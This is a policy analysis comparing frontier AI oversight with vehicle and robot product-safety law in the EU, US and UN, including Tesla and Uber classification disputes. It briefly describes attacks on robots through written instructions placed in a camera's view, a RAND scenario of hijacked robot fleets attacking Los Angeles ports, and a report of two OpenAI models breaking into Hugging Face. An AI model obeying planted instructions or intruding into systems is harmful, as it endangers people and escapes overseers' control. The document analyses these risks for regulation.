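Cars that still need a driver come under other UN regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and let the driver look away until the system alerts them to take over. Level 2 systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving come under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from UNECE, the UN body for Europe that hosts the negotiations on vehicle rules. In the EU, carmakers have to comply with it only if they install such a system, according to a recital on EUR-Lex.

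Regulation 171 leaves responsibility with the driver at all times. The car must monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, warn them, and stop if they don't respond. Approval involves an audit, track and road tests, and monitoring by the manufacturer after sale. UNECE acknowledges that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better, and that the monitoring can't detect someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Under the regulation, the driver makes up for what the system can't do, so a network can qualify at Level 2 without meeting the standard for a driverless car.

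In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first worldwide rules for automated driving. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring it after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals under a 1958 agreement.

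Regulation 185 is still a draft, although UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both versions rely on a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. One requirement is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The rules can therefore cover very different designs, but much depends on how well an authority can judge the manufacturer's argument.

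That judgement is especially difficult for end-to-end networks like those of Tesla and XPENG. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked other countries in October to consider specific requirements for these networks, because investigators can't easily see how one reached a decision, reproduce the decision or find the cause of an accident. The proposal is still at the stage of identifying issues. The new vehicle rules are therefore least ready for the type of driving model most likely to raise questions about frontier AI.

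### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Sidley found in March 2026 that no federal regulation covered automated driving in the way the EU's does. A carmaker can therefore sell a car with a new driving network, or replace the network in millions of existing cars, without federal approval. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless services.

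NHTSA's main powers apply once vehicles are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 systems, and NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the crash-reporting requirement for three years, with changes meant to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

Vehicle recalls can cover software faults. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations that school year, some after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. Waymo carried out the recall through another software update, so no car had to visit a garage.

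European type approval might not have caught this fault either. The EU requires a driverless car to obey the traffic rules of the country where it operates, but the minimum list of road tests doesn't cover every local rule and leaves out school buses. An authority would have had to think of that scenario and add it. The fault would have affected fewer cars in its first year, though, because the EU limits how many vehicles of one type a company can register annually, and the recalled fleet was twice that limit.

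The Tesla case involves many more cars, each with a driver. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. These figures can't be used to calculate a rate, because they depend on who chose to report and don't include how far the cars drove with the system on. They were enough for NHTSA to start asking whether drivers had time to correct the system's mistakes. An authority applying Regulation 171 should consider the same question before approving a system.

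NHTSA could act against both companies because their cars might be unsafe, regardless of how large the driving network was or whether it was general-purpose. It acted only after the cars had broken traffic laws on public roads.

In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA also sought comments on the UN draft, partly to inform possible US action. But Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. A flexible safety case would not meet the legal requirement that federal vehicle standards be specific and objective.

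For now, NHTSA is working on voluntary guidance for companies. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and monitoring after sale. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA may extend it.

### Machinery law and the humanoid problem

Robots in the EU come under a new Machinery Regulation that applies from 20 January 2027, as Liu notes. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them and document the result. The Regulation also deals with software more directly than the 2006 directive it replaces. Safety systems must withstand accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must log the safety software versions installed after sale. The risk assessment must also cover behaviour the machine is designed to develop later.

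The manufacturer usually carries out the assessment itself, but an outside body has to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It isn't clear whether this includes a network that was trained once and doesn't learn in use.

The phrase "safety functions" could also let a manufacturer keep the main model out of the outside assessment. Suppose a humanoid uses a vision-language-action model to do the housework and a conventional sensor to stop it when someone comes close. The manufacturer could argue that only the sensor performs a safety function and that the sensor doesn't learn. If that argument succeeded, no outside body would have to examine the model that moves the arms. The argument may fail if the model's errors could cause injuries that the sensor can't prevent, such as burns from a dropped pan of hot oil.

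Technical standards provide much of the detail. ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. Its first part is for companies that make robots, and its second for companies that install them in workplaces. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on how hard a robot may press against or strike someone, and added cybersecurity requirements. Following such a standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission has formally recognised a standard, following it can be the easiest way to show that a machine meets EU law.

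A robot arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safe when it stops, so an emergency stop is one of its most important protections. A humanoid, however, may fall if it loses power. If a 70-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, a fall releases about 600 joules, as much as a 6-kilogram weight dropped from ten metres. Designers of humanoids therefore need another safe state, such as sitting or kneeling, and the software has to keep working until the robot reaches it.

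ISO is still developing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Even once finished, it won't automatically set the requirements for a humanoid in someone's kitchen. Until then, manufacturers have to build a safety argument from general law and standards for other machines.

The United States has no equivalent of type approval for robots. The workplace safety regulator can act against an employer that exposes staff to a dangerous robot, and the consumer product regulator can seek a recall of a dangerous robot sold for home use. Both mostly act after a danger is known.

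Evidence on how well existing robot rules work with AI is limited. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, though injuries can also rise when a workplace gets busier or larger. They argue that current rules are poorly suited to highly autonomous and continuously learning machines because tests are designed for machines with stable behaviour. The new Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by including a machine's later behaviour in the risk assessment, but manufacturers can only assess changes they foresee.

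### Duty by duty

The table compares the main duties in frontier oversight with those in product law. "Stricter" means the product rule requires more than frontier oversight typically does.

| Frontier duty | EU driverless-car rules | US vehicle rules | EU machinery rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing in defined conditions | Stricter | Little before sale | Yes, mostly by the manufacturer |
| Assessing misuse | Partly | Partly, through recalls | Partly |
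| Preventing theft of the weights | Partly, for the copy in the car | None | None |
| Looking for unexpected general capabilities | None | None | None |
| Reassessing after an update | Stricter | Only through recalls | Only for some changes |
| Reporting incidents | Stricter | Stricter for crashes | Limited |
| Duties before sale | Stricter | Self-certification | Yes, with outside assessment for some machines |

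**Testing.** Vehicle inspectors check whether a car behaves safely within the conditions its manufacturer has specified, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Frontier evaluators try to discover the worst that a model could help someone do, in any setting. In the EU, vehicle testing is stricter because an independent authority takes part and can refuse approval. But outside the specified conditions, the car only has to recognise that it should no longer be driving.

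In vehicle law, misuse includes a passenger interfering with the controls and a hacker taking over the car. The United States can deal with hacking through recalls. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took remote control of a Jeep. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker might also manipulate a robot that uses a vision-language-action model by placing an image or written instruction where its camera will see it. This less familiar attack needs no unauthorised access to the software, so ordinary cybersecurity measures may not stop it. A manufacturer in the EU should still include the attack in its risk assessment if it is foreseeable. Neither vehicle nor machinery law covers someone using the robot's model to get help with a weapon.

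**Theft of the weights.** UN Regulation 155 partly covers this, because its list of threats includes the copying of proprietary software from a vehicle. A carmaker therefore has to consider someone extracting the driving network from a parked car, although the regulation is aimed at piracy rather than dangerous capabilities. It doesn't set a level of security for the data centre where the company trains the network. Machinery law protects software against corruption, but copying software doesn't corrupt it. A duty to protect the weights from theft would be pointless for OpenVLA and Cosmos 3, because their developers have published the weights.

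No product rule covers **unexpected general capabilities**. As in China, a car or humanoid robot could pass every product test even if its model could write effective malicious code. This gap matters little for Tesla's driving network if, as seems likely, it can only drive. It matters more for Gemini Robotics, whose planning model keeps the knowledge and language abilities of the Gemini model it is built on. In that case, the EU's duties on general-purpose models can fill the gap in machinery law.

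The EU's vehicle rules are more precise about updates than frontier AI laws are. Manufacturers must consider how every update affects a vehicle's approval and keep track of versions, while California requires a new report only when a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model. But vehicle law developed around faults that appear in one car at a time, and a bad update can make a whole fleet dangerous at once. In October the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for such failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

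Machinery law is weaker on this point. A company has to assess a machine again after a "substantial modification", but the definition excludes changes that the original manufacturer foresaw or planned. A robot maker that announced regular model updates from the start could argue that none of them is a substantial modification. The maker would still be responsible if an update made the robot unsafe.

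**Incident reports.** Under the EU's driverless-car rules, manufacturers must report a collision "without delay" if the system was driving and someone needed medical help. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have up to 10 days to report a death involving a model with systemic risk. Car manufacturers must also report less serious problems, including some where nobody was hurt, and give the authority yearly figures on the system's performance per hour or kilometre. Regulators can use those figures to tell whether a fleet is becoming more dangerous. Robot makers currently have no comparable duty.

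**Duties before sale.** Europe requires driverless cars to be approved before they are sold. This is much stricter than frontier AI oversight, which usually requires developers to assess and document a model but not to get permission to release it. In the United States, frontier AI rules are in some respects the stricter ones. A large frontier developer in California has to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary when it releases a new model, while a carmaker can send a new driving network to its customers without publishing a safety case.

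## Who decides the category, and do firms exploit it?

Under almost every rule compared so far, the company first decides which category its product belongs to, and an authority can correct it later. This gives companies room to avoid duties. In 2016, for example, Uber openly refused to apply for a permit that California said its test cars needed. In 2025 California found that Tesla had misled customers about what its cars could do, but it did not find that Tesla had put the cars in the wrong legal category. There is much less evidence on frontier AI rules, partly because the EU has been able to enforce its rules only since August 2026.

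### Who classifies and what an error costs

| Regime | Who decides first | Who can overrule | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Developer | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU high-risk AI in cars and machines | Manufacturer | Vehicle and machinery authorities | Penalties under vehicle or machinery law |
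| US Order 14409 | NSA director | The order gives no right of appeal | None, as the duties are voluntary |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Developer | State attorney general, through the courts | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
| Chinese rules for generated content | Service provider | Internet regulator and other agencies | Orders to correct the service or suspend it |
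| US driving automation levels | Carmaker | NHTSA, or a state for its own permits | Recall, or loss of a state permit or licence |
| Seoul commitments | Company that signed | Nobody | Criticism |

The government makes the first decision about the category only under Order 14409, and that decision carries no compulsory duties. In the EU and China, an authority examines a car before anyone can sell it, but the carmaker chooses which rules to apply under. On the SAE scale, a system's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do. A system that can drive for an hour without help is still Level 2 if the manufacturer designed it for a driver who supervises. An authority can test whether the car meets the Level 2 requirements more easily than it can test what the manufacturer intended.

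The EU's fixed maximum of €15 million matters most to small companies. Three per cent of turnover exceeds that amount only when annual turnover is above €500 million, so a humanoid start-up with €20 million in annual sales could in theory be fined three quarters of that sum. The start-up would be less exposed in California, where the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

### Notifying the Commission, or notifying no one

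In the EU, the developer calculates whether its model has used enough training compute to be presumed to have systemic risk. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve chips in advance and so know roughly how much compute they will use. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. It has to give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep checking throughout the model's life, since later training also counts.

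The developer can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and would normally use benchmark results or forecasts to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. NVIDIA could try this for its world model, Cosmos 3 Super. A developer can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage a risk that the model still poses.

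A firm can't delay its duties by making a weak argument either, since they apply while the Commission considers it. If the Commission accepts an argument and later learns that it rested on misleading information, the Commission can reverse its decision.

Failing to notify the Commission of a model is riskier, because the Commission can designate the model anyway if it discovers it, and can fine the developer. The developer's duties date from the day the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

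All of this assumes that the model is general-purpose. A company that decides its model isn't general-purpose notifies no one, however much compute it used. Suppose a humanoid maker uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that outputs only movements. The model fails the Commission's usual criterion, so its status depends on the residual test for exceptional cases. If it passes that test, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. The company applies the test itself, and the Act doesn't require it to publish the result.

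By contrast, Mayer Brown note that a company relying on certain other exceptions in the Act for high-risk uses, for example because its recruitment software only does preparatory work, must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can then check the doubtful cases registered there. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, but authorities can't use that list to find models that developers kept off it.

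The Commission would therefore have to learn of a wrong decision from another source, such as a complaint or a published compute estimate. Even then, its power to demand documents applies to providers of general-purpose models, so a company that denied being such a provider might dispute the request.

### What a company says its product is for

For AI inside products, classification depends partly on the system's *intended purpose*. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, marketing, sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. A company can therefore influence how its product is classified by changing how it describes it.

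The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 limit how far firms can exploit this. If a company presents its AI as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's examples or advertising promote it. Any limits have to be clear, specific and the same in all the company's materials. National authorities supervise the company's assessment.

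This matters for products like Google's robot planner, which the company promotes for homes and workplaces even though its terms rule out most work near people. The draft guidelines cover AI systems and Google supplies a model, so they would mainly affect a company that built a robot around it. A robot maker would have a weak case if its terms forbade work near people but its advertising showed the robot helping someone out of a chair. But the guidelines aren't final, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

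A company also can't change what happens when its product fails. In another part of the same draft, the European Commission says providers have a high degree of control over classification when it depends on whether a component has a safety function, and less when it depends on whether the component's failure would be dangerous. The evidence for that danger is the system's design and the ways it can fail. For example, AI that makes a gas boiler burn fuel more efficiently has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Similarly, calling a 70-kilogram humanoid a companion wouldn't stop its AI from being a safety component if a fault could injure someone.

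The law firm Arthur Cox also notes that, under the draft, having a human involved has no effect on whether a system is high-risk. Driving automation levels do depend on the human's role. If a carmaker designs its system for a supervising driver, the car is Level 2, and the testing permits and driverless-car rules mostly don't apply. Companies therefore have more to gain from promising human supervision under vehicle law than under the AI Act, and the best-documented disputes over classification are about that promise.

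### Four behaviours that can look alike

A product that escapes a rule may do so for any of these reasons:

- **Being correctly outside.** The product doesn't meet the definition, and the company hasn't done anything to bring that about.
- **Designing to stay outside.** The company changes the product so that it doesn't meet the definition. This is legal, and it can even be what the rule was meant to achieve.
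- **Mislabelling.** The company describes the product to an authority or to customers as something it isn't.
- **Lobbying.** The company tries to persuade lawmakers to change the definition or add an exemption.

Most robot and driving models are probably correctly classified as outside frontier AI, at least where the definition depends on compute. Figure AI could have trained Helix with a hundred times as much compute and still been below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so it had no need to limit compute to stay under it.

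It is harder to tell whether a company designed a system to stay outside the category, because companies rarely have only one reason for a design. Under the EU's rules, companies do benefit from certain choices, such as putting speech and movement in separate models or distilling a small model from a large one.

A firm's design may be an attempt to avoid the law if it would make little sense without that law. Neither XPENG's design nor Google's is evidence of this. XPENG's driving network is outside the EU's criterion because it produces no language, but the company's reason for that design is speed, which would matter in any country. Google uses separate models for speech and movement, but it gains little from this under the EU's lifecycle rule.

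### Uber's refusal in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, with an employee behind the wheel. It had no permit to test autonomous vehicles in California and refused to apply for one. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Uber argued that its cars couldn't do this yet because an employee had to watch the road the whole time. It compared them to cars with driver assistance that were already on sale.

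The wording partly supported Uber's argument, but California's testing rules at the time required every company to have a trained person watching the road. If Uber had been right, no car would have needed a testing permit until it was good enough to drive without a tester. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rejected the argument and revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars a week after the launch. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit, and got a California permit the following March.

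Uber was resisting disclosure as much as the need for permission. The permit cost only $150 to apply for, and its main continuing requirements were to report collisions and publish a yearly count of *disengagements*, the times when the test driver had to take over or the system handed back control.

This comes close to mislabelling, since Uber advertised the cars as self-driving while telling the state that the law on self-driving cars didn't apply to them. But Uber made its argument in public, so the DMV could answer it within days, and officials could see the cars in the street. It would be much harder for officials to notice if a robot company privately decided that its model was narrow.

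### Tesla at Level 2

Tesla relied on much the same distinction with more success. In late 2020, as it began releasing an early version of Full Self-Driving to selected customers, its lawyers told the DMV that the system was Level 2 and would probably remain so when it was released to all customers. Customers therefore didn't need a testing permit, and Tesla didn't have to report their collisions and disengagements to the state as Waymo did for its test cars. Tesla held a testing permit but for years reported few or no autonomous miles under it.

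The level also affects which crashes companies must report to the federal government. Since 2021, NHTSA has required them to report some minor crashes involving systems at Level 3 and above that they don't have to report for Level 2 systems. Comparisons of Tesla's crash record with Waymo's therefore use figures collected under different rules.

In July 2025 Tesla started a ride service around San Francisco with a person in the driver's seat, using a state permit for hired cars with drivers. A driverless service would have needed further permits from the DMV and the state's transport regulator.

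Whether Level 2 was the right category depends on what counts as the system's design. Critics argue that a company testing software meant to drive alone is testing a Level 4 system, even if a person has to supervise it for now. Musk supported their case when he publicly predicted in July 2020 that the basic functions for full autonomy would be complete that year. But according to the DMV's notes of a call in March 2021, a Tesla engineer said privately that Musk's forecasts didn't match engineering reality and that the cars were at Level 2.

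Unlike Uber, which was testing a prototype with employees, Tesla was selling a product for customers to supervise. The distinction is reasonable in law but less convincing as safety policy, because an ordinary customer has less training than a test driver and the state receives less information about how the system performs.

### The marketing case

California did act against how Tesla described these systems to buyers. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), Tesla's marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" from May 2021. It also described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV found that the cars couldn't operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements ran and still couldn't in December 2025.

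The DMV filed the accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. The judge found both names misleading and placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence.

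By then Tesla had renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It also stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV decided not to suspend its licence, according to the Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026). Tesla had not lost a day of sales to a suspension in the nearly five years since the advertisements began.

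Tesla had defended itself partly by arguing that the DMV had waited too long. The company pointed out that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, and also claimed a constitutional right to use them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023). The delay doesn't make the names accurate, but it shows a weakness of letting companies classify and describe their own products, since a description that no regulator challenges for years can come to seem approved.

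Tesla still disputes the finding. It sued to overturn the ruling on 13 February 2026, a few days before the DMV announced that it wouldn't suspend Tesla's licence, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla said the DMV had baselessly called it a false advertiser.

In a separate case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla customers couldn't sue as a group because nothing proved that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling leaves open whether the statement was false.

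The DMV's ruling is good evidence of mislabelling towards customers, but not that Tesla chose the wrong automation level to avoid permits. If anything, it supports Tesla's choice of level, because the DMV found that the cars couldn't drive themselves, as Tesla's lawyers had told the DMV in 2020. Tesla benefited from describing the cars modestly to the regulator and ambitiously to buyers. This is harder to do if all of a company's statements are read together, as the EU's draft guidelines would do to establish intended purpose.

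The Level 2 category also helps Tesla in court, where the company argues that drivers who crash with the system on had agreed to supervise it and are responsible. Juries don't always fully accept this. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash, even though the driver, who was assigned the rest, had been reaching for a dropped phone. Choosing a category can therefore reduce a company's duties before an accident more reliably than it reduces liability for one.

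### Who moved the line for machines

Lobbying, by contrast, doesn't require a company to misdescribe anything. For robots, the most important recent change to a definition or exemption was the EU's decision to remove machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. Machine makers had the clearest interest in this change, and their trade associations had long complained about overlapping rules.

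The titles of the legislative texts suggest roughly when the change came. A Council negotiating text from early 2026 proposed amending two laws, the AI Act and the regulation on aviation safety. The title of the final regulation, dated 8 July, also lists the Machinery Regulation, so negotiators probably agreed on the machinery arrangements between the two texts. The titles don't prove this, because lawmakers could have moved machinery to the other list by amending the AI Act alone. They presumably needed to amend machinery law only so that the Commission could write AI requirements into it.

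Neither text identifies who asked for the change or who opposed it. An industry's interest in an exemption is a reason to look for lobbying, but governments with large machinery industries had their own reasons to support the move, and some lawmakers may simply have wanted to avoid duplication. The outcome also doesn't look like a complete win for industry, since the Commission still has to add matching AI requirements to machinery law by a fixed date.

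The evidence of lobbying is clearer for general-purpose AI. In 2022, while lawmakers were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, OpenAI told EU officials that its language model GPT-3 wasn't a high-risk system in itself. The final Act instead created separate duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since the danger of a language model depends partly on its use, and the fact that OpenAI lobbied doesn't show that it changed the outcome. This matters for robots because whether a robot's network is subject to duties of its own now depends on whether it counts as a general-purpose model under the Act.

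### Why frontier rules give so little evidence

A robot or driving company could exploit a frontier rule by describing a general model as narrow or by keeping its reported compute just below a threshold. None of the cases above shows a company doing either, but an outsider usually couldn't tell, because Tesla and Google don't publish the training compute of their driving and robot models. NVIDIA is the exception among the makers of the test models. Outsiders can work out that Cosmos 3 Super is close to the EU's threshold only because NVIDIA published its token counts and chip speeds, which suggests the company wasn't trying to hide how much compute it used.

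Authorities have also had little time to find anything. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote it and whose law firm represents model providers, reads the requests as a sign that the office expects companies to have already checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they have systemic risk. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, so a company that had wrongly decided it wasn't one might not have received any.

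The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office has opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. These could help with robots, because an engineer or a customer is more likely than an official to know that a supposedly narrow model can do much more.

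So far the Commission has focused on the large language model companies. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the Commission depended on a blog post to learn of a break-in at another company, it is unlikely to hear about a carmaker's internal memo on why the carmaker's model isn't general-purpose.

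National authorities, which will supervise most AI in products, are less prepared. The deadline for telling the Commission which office would be their single point of contact was August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly done so.

A year without a reported case is strong evidence against exploitation only if authorities and journalists would probably have exposed it. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that at least one robot or driving company is exploiting the frontier rules. If authorities and journalists had a 90 per cent chance of exposing such a company within the year, the lack of a reported case should lower the probability of exploitation to about 9 per cent. If they had only a 10 per cent chance, the probability should fall to about 47 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a small office that began using its powers in August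 is surely nearer the second case.

A better reason to doubt that exploitation is common at present is that most robot models are so far below the thresholds that few companies would gain from it. A robot company whose model approaches 10^25 FLOP will have to decide whether the model is general, and deciding that it is will cost the company money.

Differences between what a company tells investors and what it tells regulators would reveal more than silence, as they did with Tesla. XPENG, for example, promotes the shared architecture of its cars, humanoids and flying vehicles, yet it could reasonably tell the Commission that its driving network can only drive. That claim would be false if one trained network ran all three, and an official would probably need access to the networks to find out.

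## Does the gap matter, and how could the line be redrawn?

The argument for extending frontier oversight to more robots and cars has three premises:

- Some capable robot and driving models are outside every frontier definition.
- Product safety rules miss some of the risks these models pose.
- The missed risks are of a kind or scale that frontier oversight exists to deal with.

The claims about definitions and product rules are fairly well supported, but the claim about kind and scale is weaker. It holds for an attack on thousands of robots at once, though testing the robots' own models for dangerous knowledge would do little to prevent such an attack. If the missed risks are mostly ordinary accidents, the answer is better product rules.

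### Capable models outside the definitions

Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.5 is a good example of the gap. Alt and colleagues are impressed by how well it works in kitchens and bedrooms that were new to it. Its estimated training compute is below even the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models, and Physical Intelligence hasn't signed either of the main voluntary commitments. Tesla's driving network also falls outside the definition, because it can only drive.

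Much depends on what "capable" means, though. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that published robot models typically succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts on controlled benchmarks. Alt and colleagues cite tests in which models trained on large and varied robot data failed at tasks that weren't in their training. A defender of the current definitions could say that the definitions exclude these models because they can't yet do much.

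That defence may not last. Companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot models and humanoids, by the institute's count. If one of them produces a robot that can do most household work, its model might still have too little training compute, or the wrong kind of output, to meet a frontier definition.

### What product safety rules miss

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into four classes. Physical risks are deliberate and accidental harm. Informational risks are privacy violations and misinformation. Economic risks include job losses, inequality and concentrated power. Social risks include discrimination, unclear responsibility and unhealthy attachment to robots.

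They then rated how well existing policies in the US, EU and UK deal with each risk for classic robots, autonomous vehicles and AI agents without bodies. Economic risks got the lowest rating for all three technologies, as did attachment to robots. Physical risks were at least partly covered everywhere. So the largest gaps they found concern problems that frontier oversight wasn't designed for either.

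Their more specific findings about physical safety are stronger evidence. They found no suitable process for certifying robots that can move through homes, shops and schools, few benchmarks for testing such robots, and vague rules on monitoring them after sale. The policies they regard as promising mostly apply to vehicles. For example, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, legally responsible while a car drives itself. A proposed US programme, AV STEP, would have manufacturers share details of how they develop and operate automated vehicles. Robots that care for elderly people have no equivalent of either policy.

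The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to a wider range of robots, but one of its rules fits general-purpose robots badly. A machine may not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", as Perlo and colleagues quote it. This is sensible for a welding arm, but people will buy a household robot because they can ask it for things nobody listed in advance. Its manufacturer would have to either define the task so broadly that the rule barely restricted the robot, or give up much of what makes the robot useful.

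At least one gap they report isn't real. They describe the EU's record-keeping rules as contradictory because machinery law requires records of a machine's safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. A manufacturer that keeps its records for a year complies with both.

The gap for home robots is wider in the United States. Ingold (2026) points out in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* that anyone can already order a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree for $4,900. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees such products, but its rules are for goods that change little after they leave the factory. It has no mandatory standard for consumer robots with AI, even though a software update can change a robot's behavior overnight.

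Liu thinks many rules exist but institutions respond too slowly, a problem he calls governance lag. It has three forms: authorities can't see where companies are using robots, they are slow to act on what they do see, and help reaches affected workers late. He considers governance lag the biggest risk of embodied AI because it determines whether anyone can deal with the other risks in time.

Liu is mainly concerned with work. In one of his examples, regulators would review a warehouse company if its robots' operating hours rose by more than 20 per cent in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10 per cent. He concedes that there is little direct data on robots that run on general models. But his point about visibility also applies to safety. Robot statistics give the number of industrial robots per 10,000 workers but not the model each one runs, so a regulator who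 learned of a dangerous flaw in one model couldn't tell how many robots had it. Liu would require large users to report the model version, the site and the hours of operation.

Even if product rules miss some risks, frontier oversight may not be the right way to address them. MLex (2026) reported from a summit in Singapore that most AI rules were designed for harmful content and other model outputs, while robots raise problems more like those in aviation. Speakers wanted machines to be continuously tested and monitored while in use. It isn't clear that a regulator of frontier models would do this better than a regulator of vehicles.

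### Are these frontier dangers?

The best case that the gap matters comes from *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, which Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) wrote for the think tank RAND. They worry that an attacker could take over many robots at once, perhaps through a shared flaw or a malicious update. In one scenario, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

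An attack like that would easily be large enough to count as a catastrophe under California's SB 53, but it depends on many things that don't exist yet. The worst scenarios combine millions of mobile, dexterous robots with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and they think existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

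More importantly, the attacker's AI would supply most of the intelligence. The models in the hijacked robots could be small and contain no information about explosives, so tests for dangerous knowledge would find nothing. The danger comes from how many robots share an update system, how strong they are and how easily an attacker can get in. The model that found the flaw and planned the attack would be a frontier model, which frontier oversight already aims to cover. This is an argument for strict security rules for large fleets, whatever model the robots run.

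Some features of robots make an attack harder to stop. The Physical AI Safety Institute notes that developers prefer to run models on the robot itself, to avoid delays and lost connections. This gives a company less control than it has over a chatbot on its own servers, where it can cut off a dangerous user. Alt and colleagues add that shutting down a fleet might mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes.

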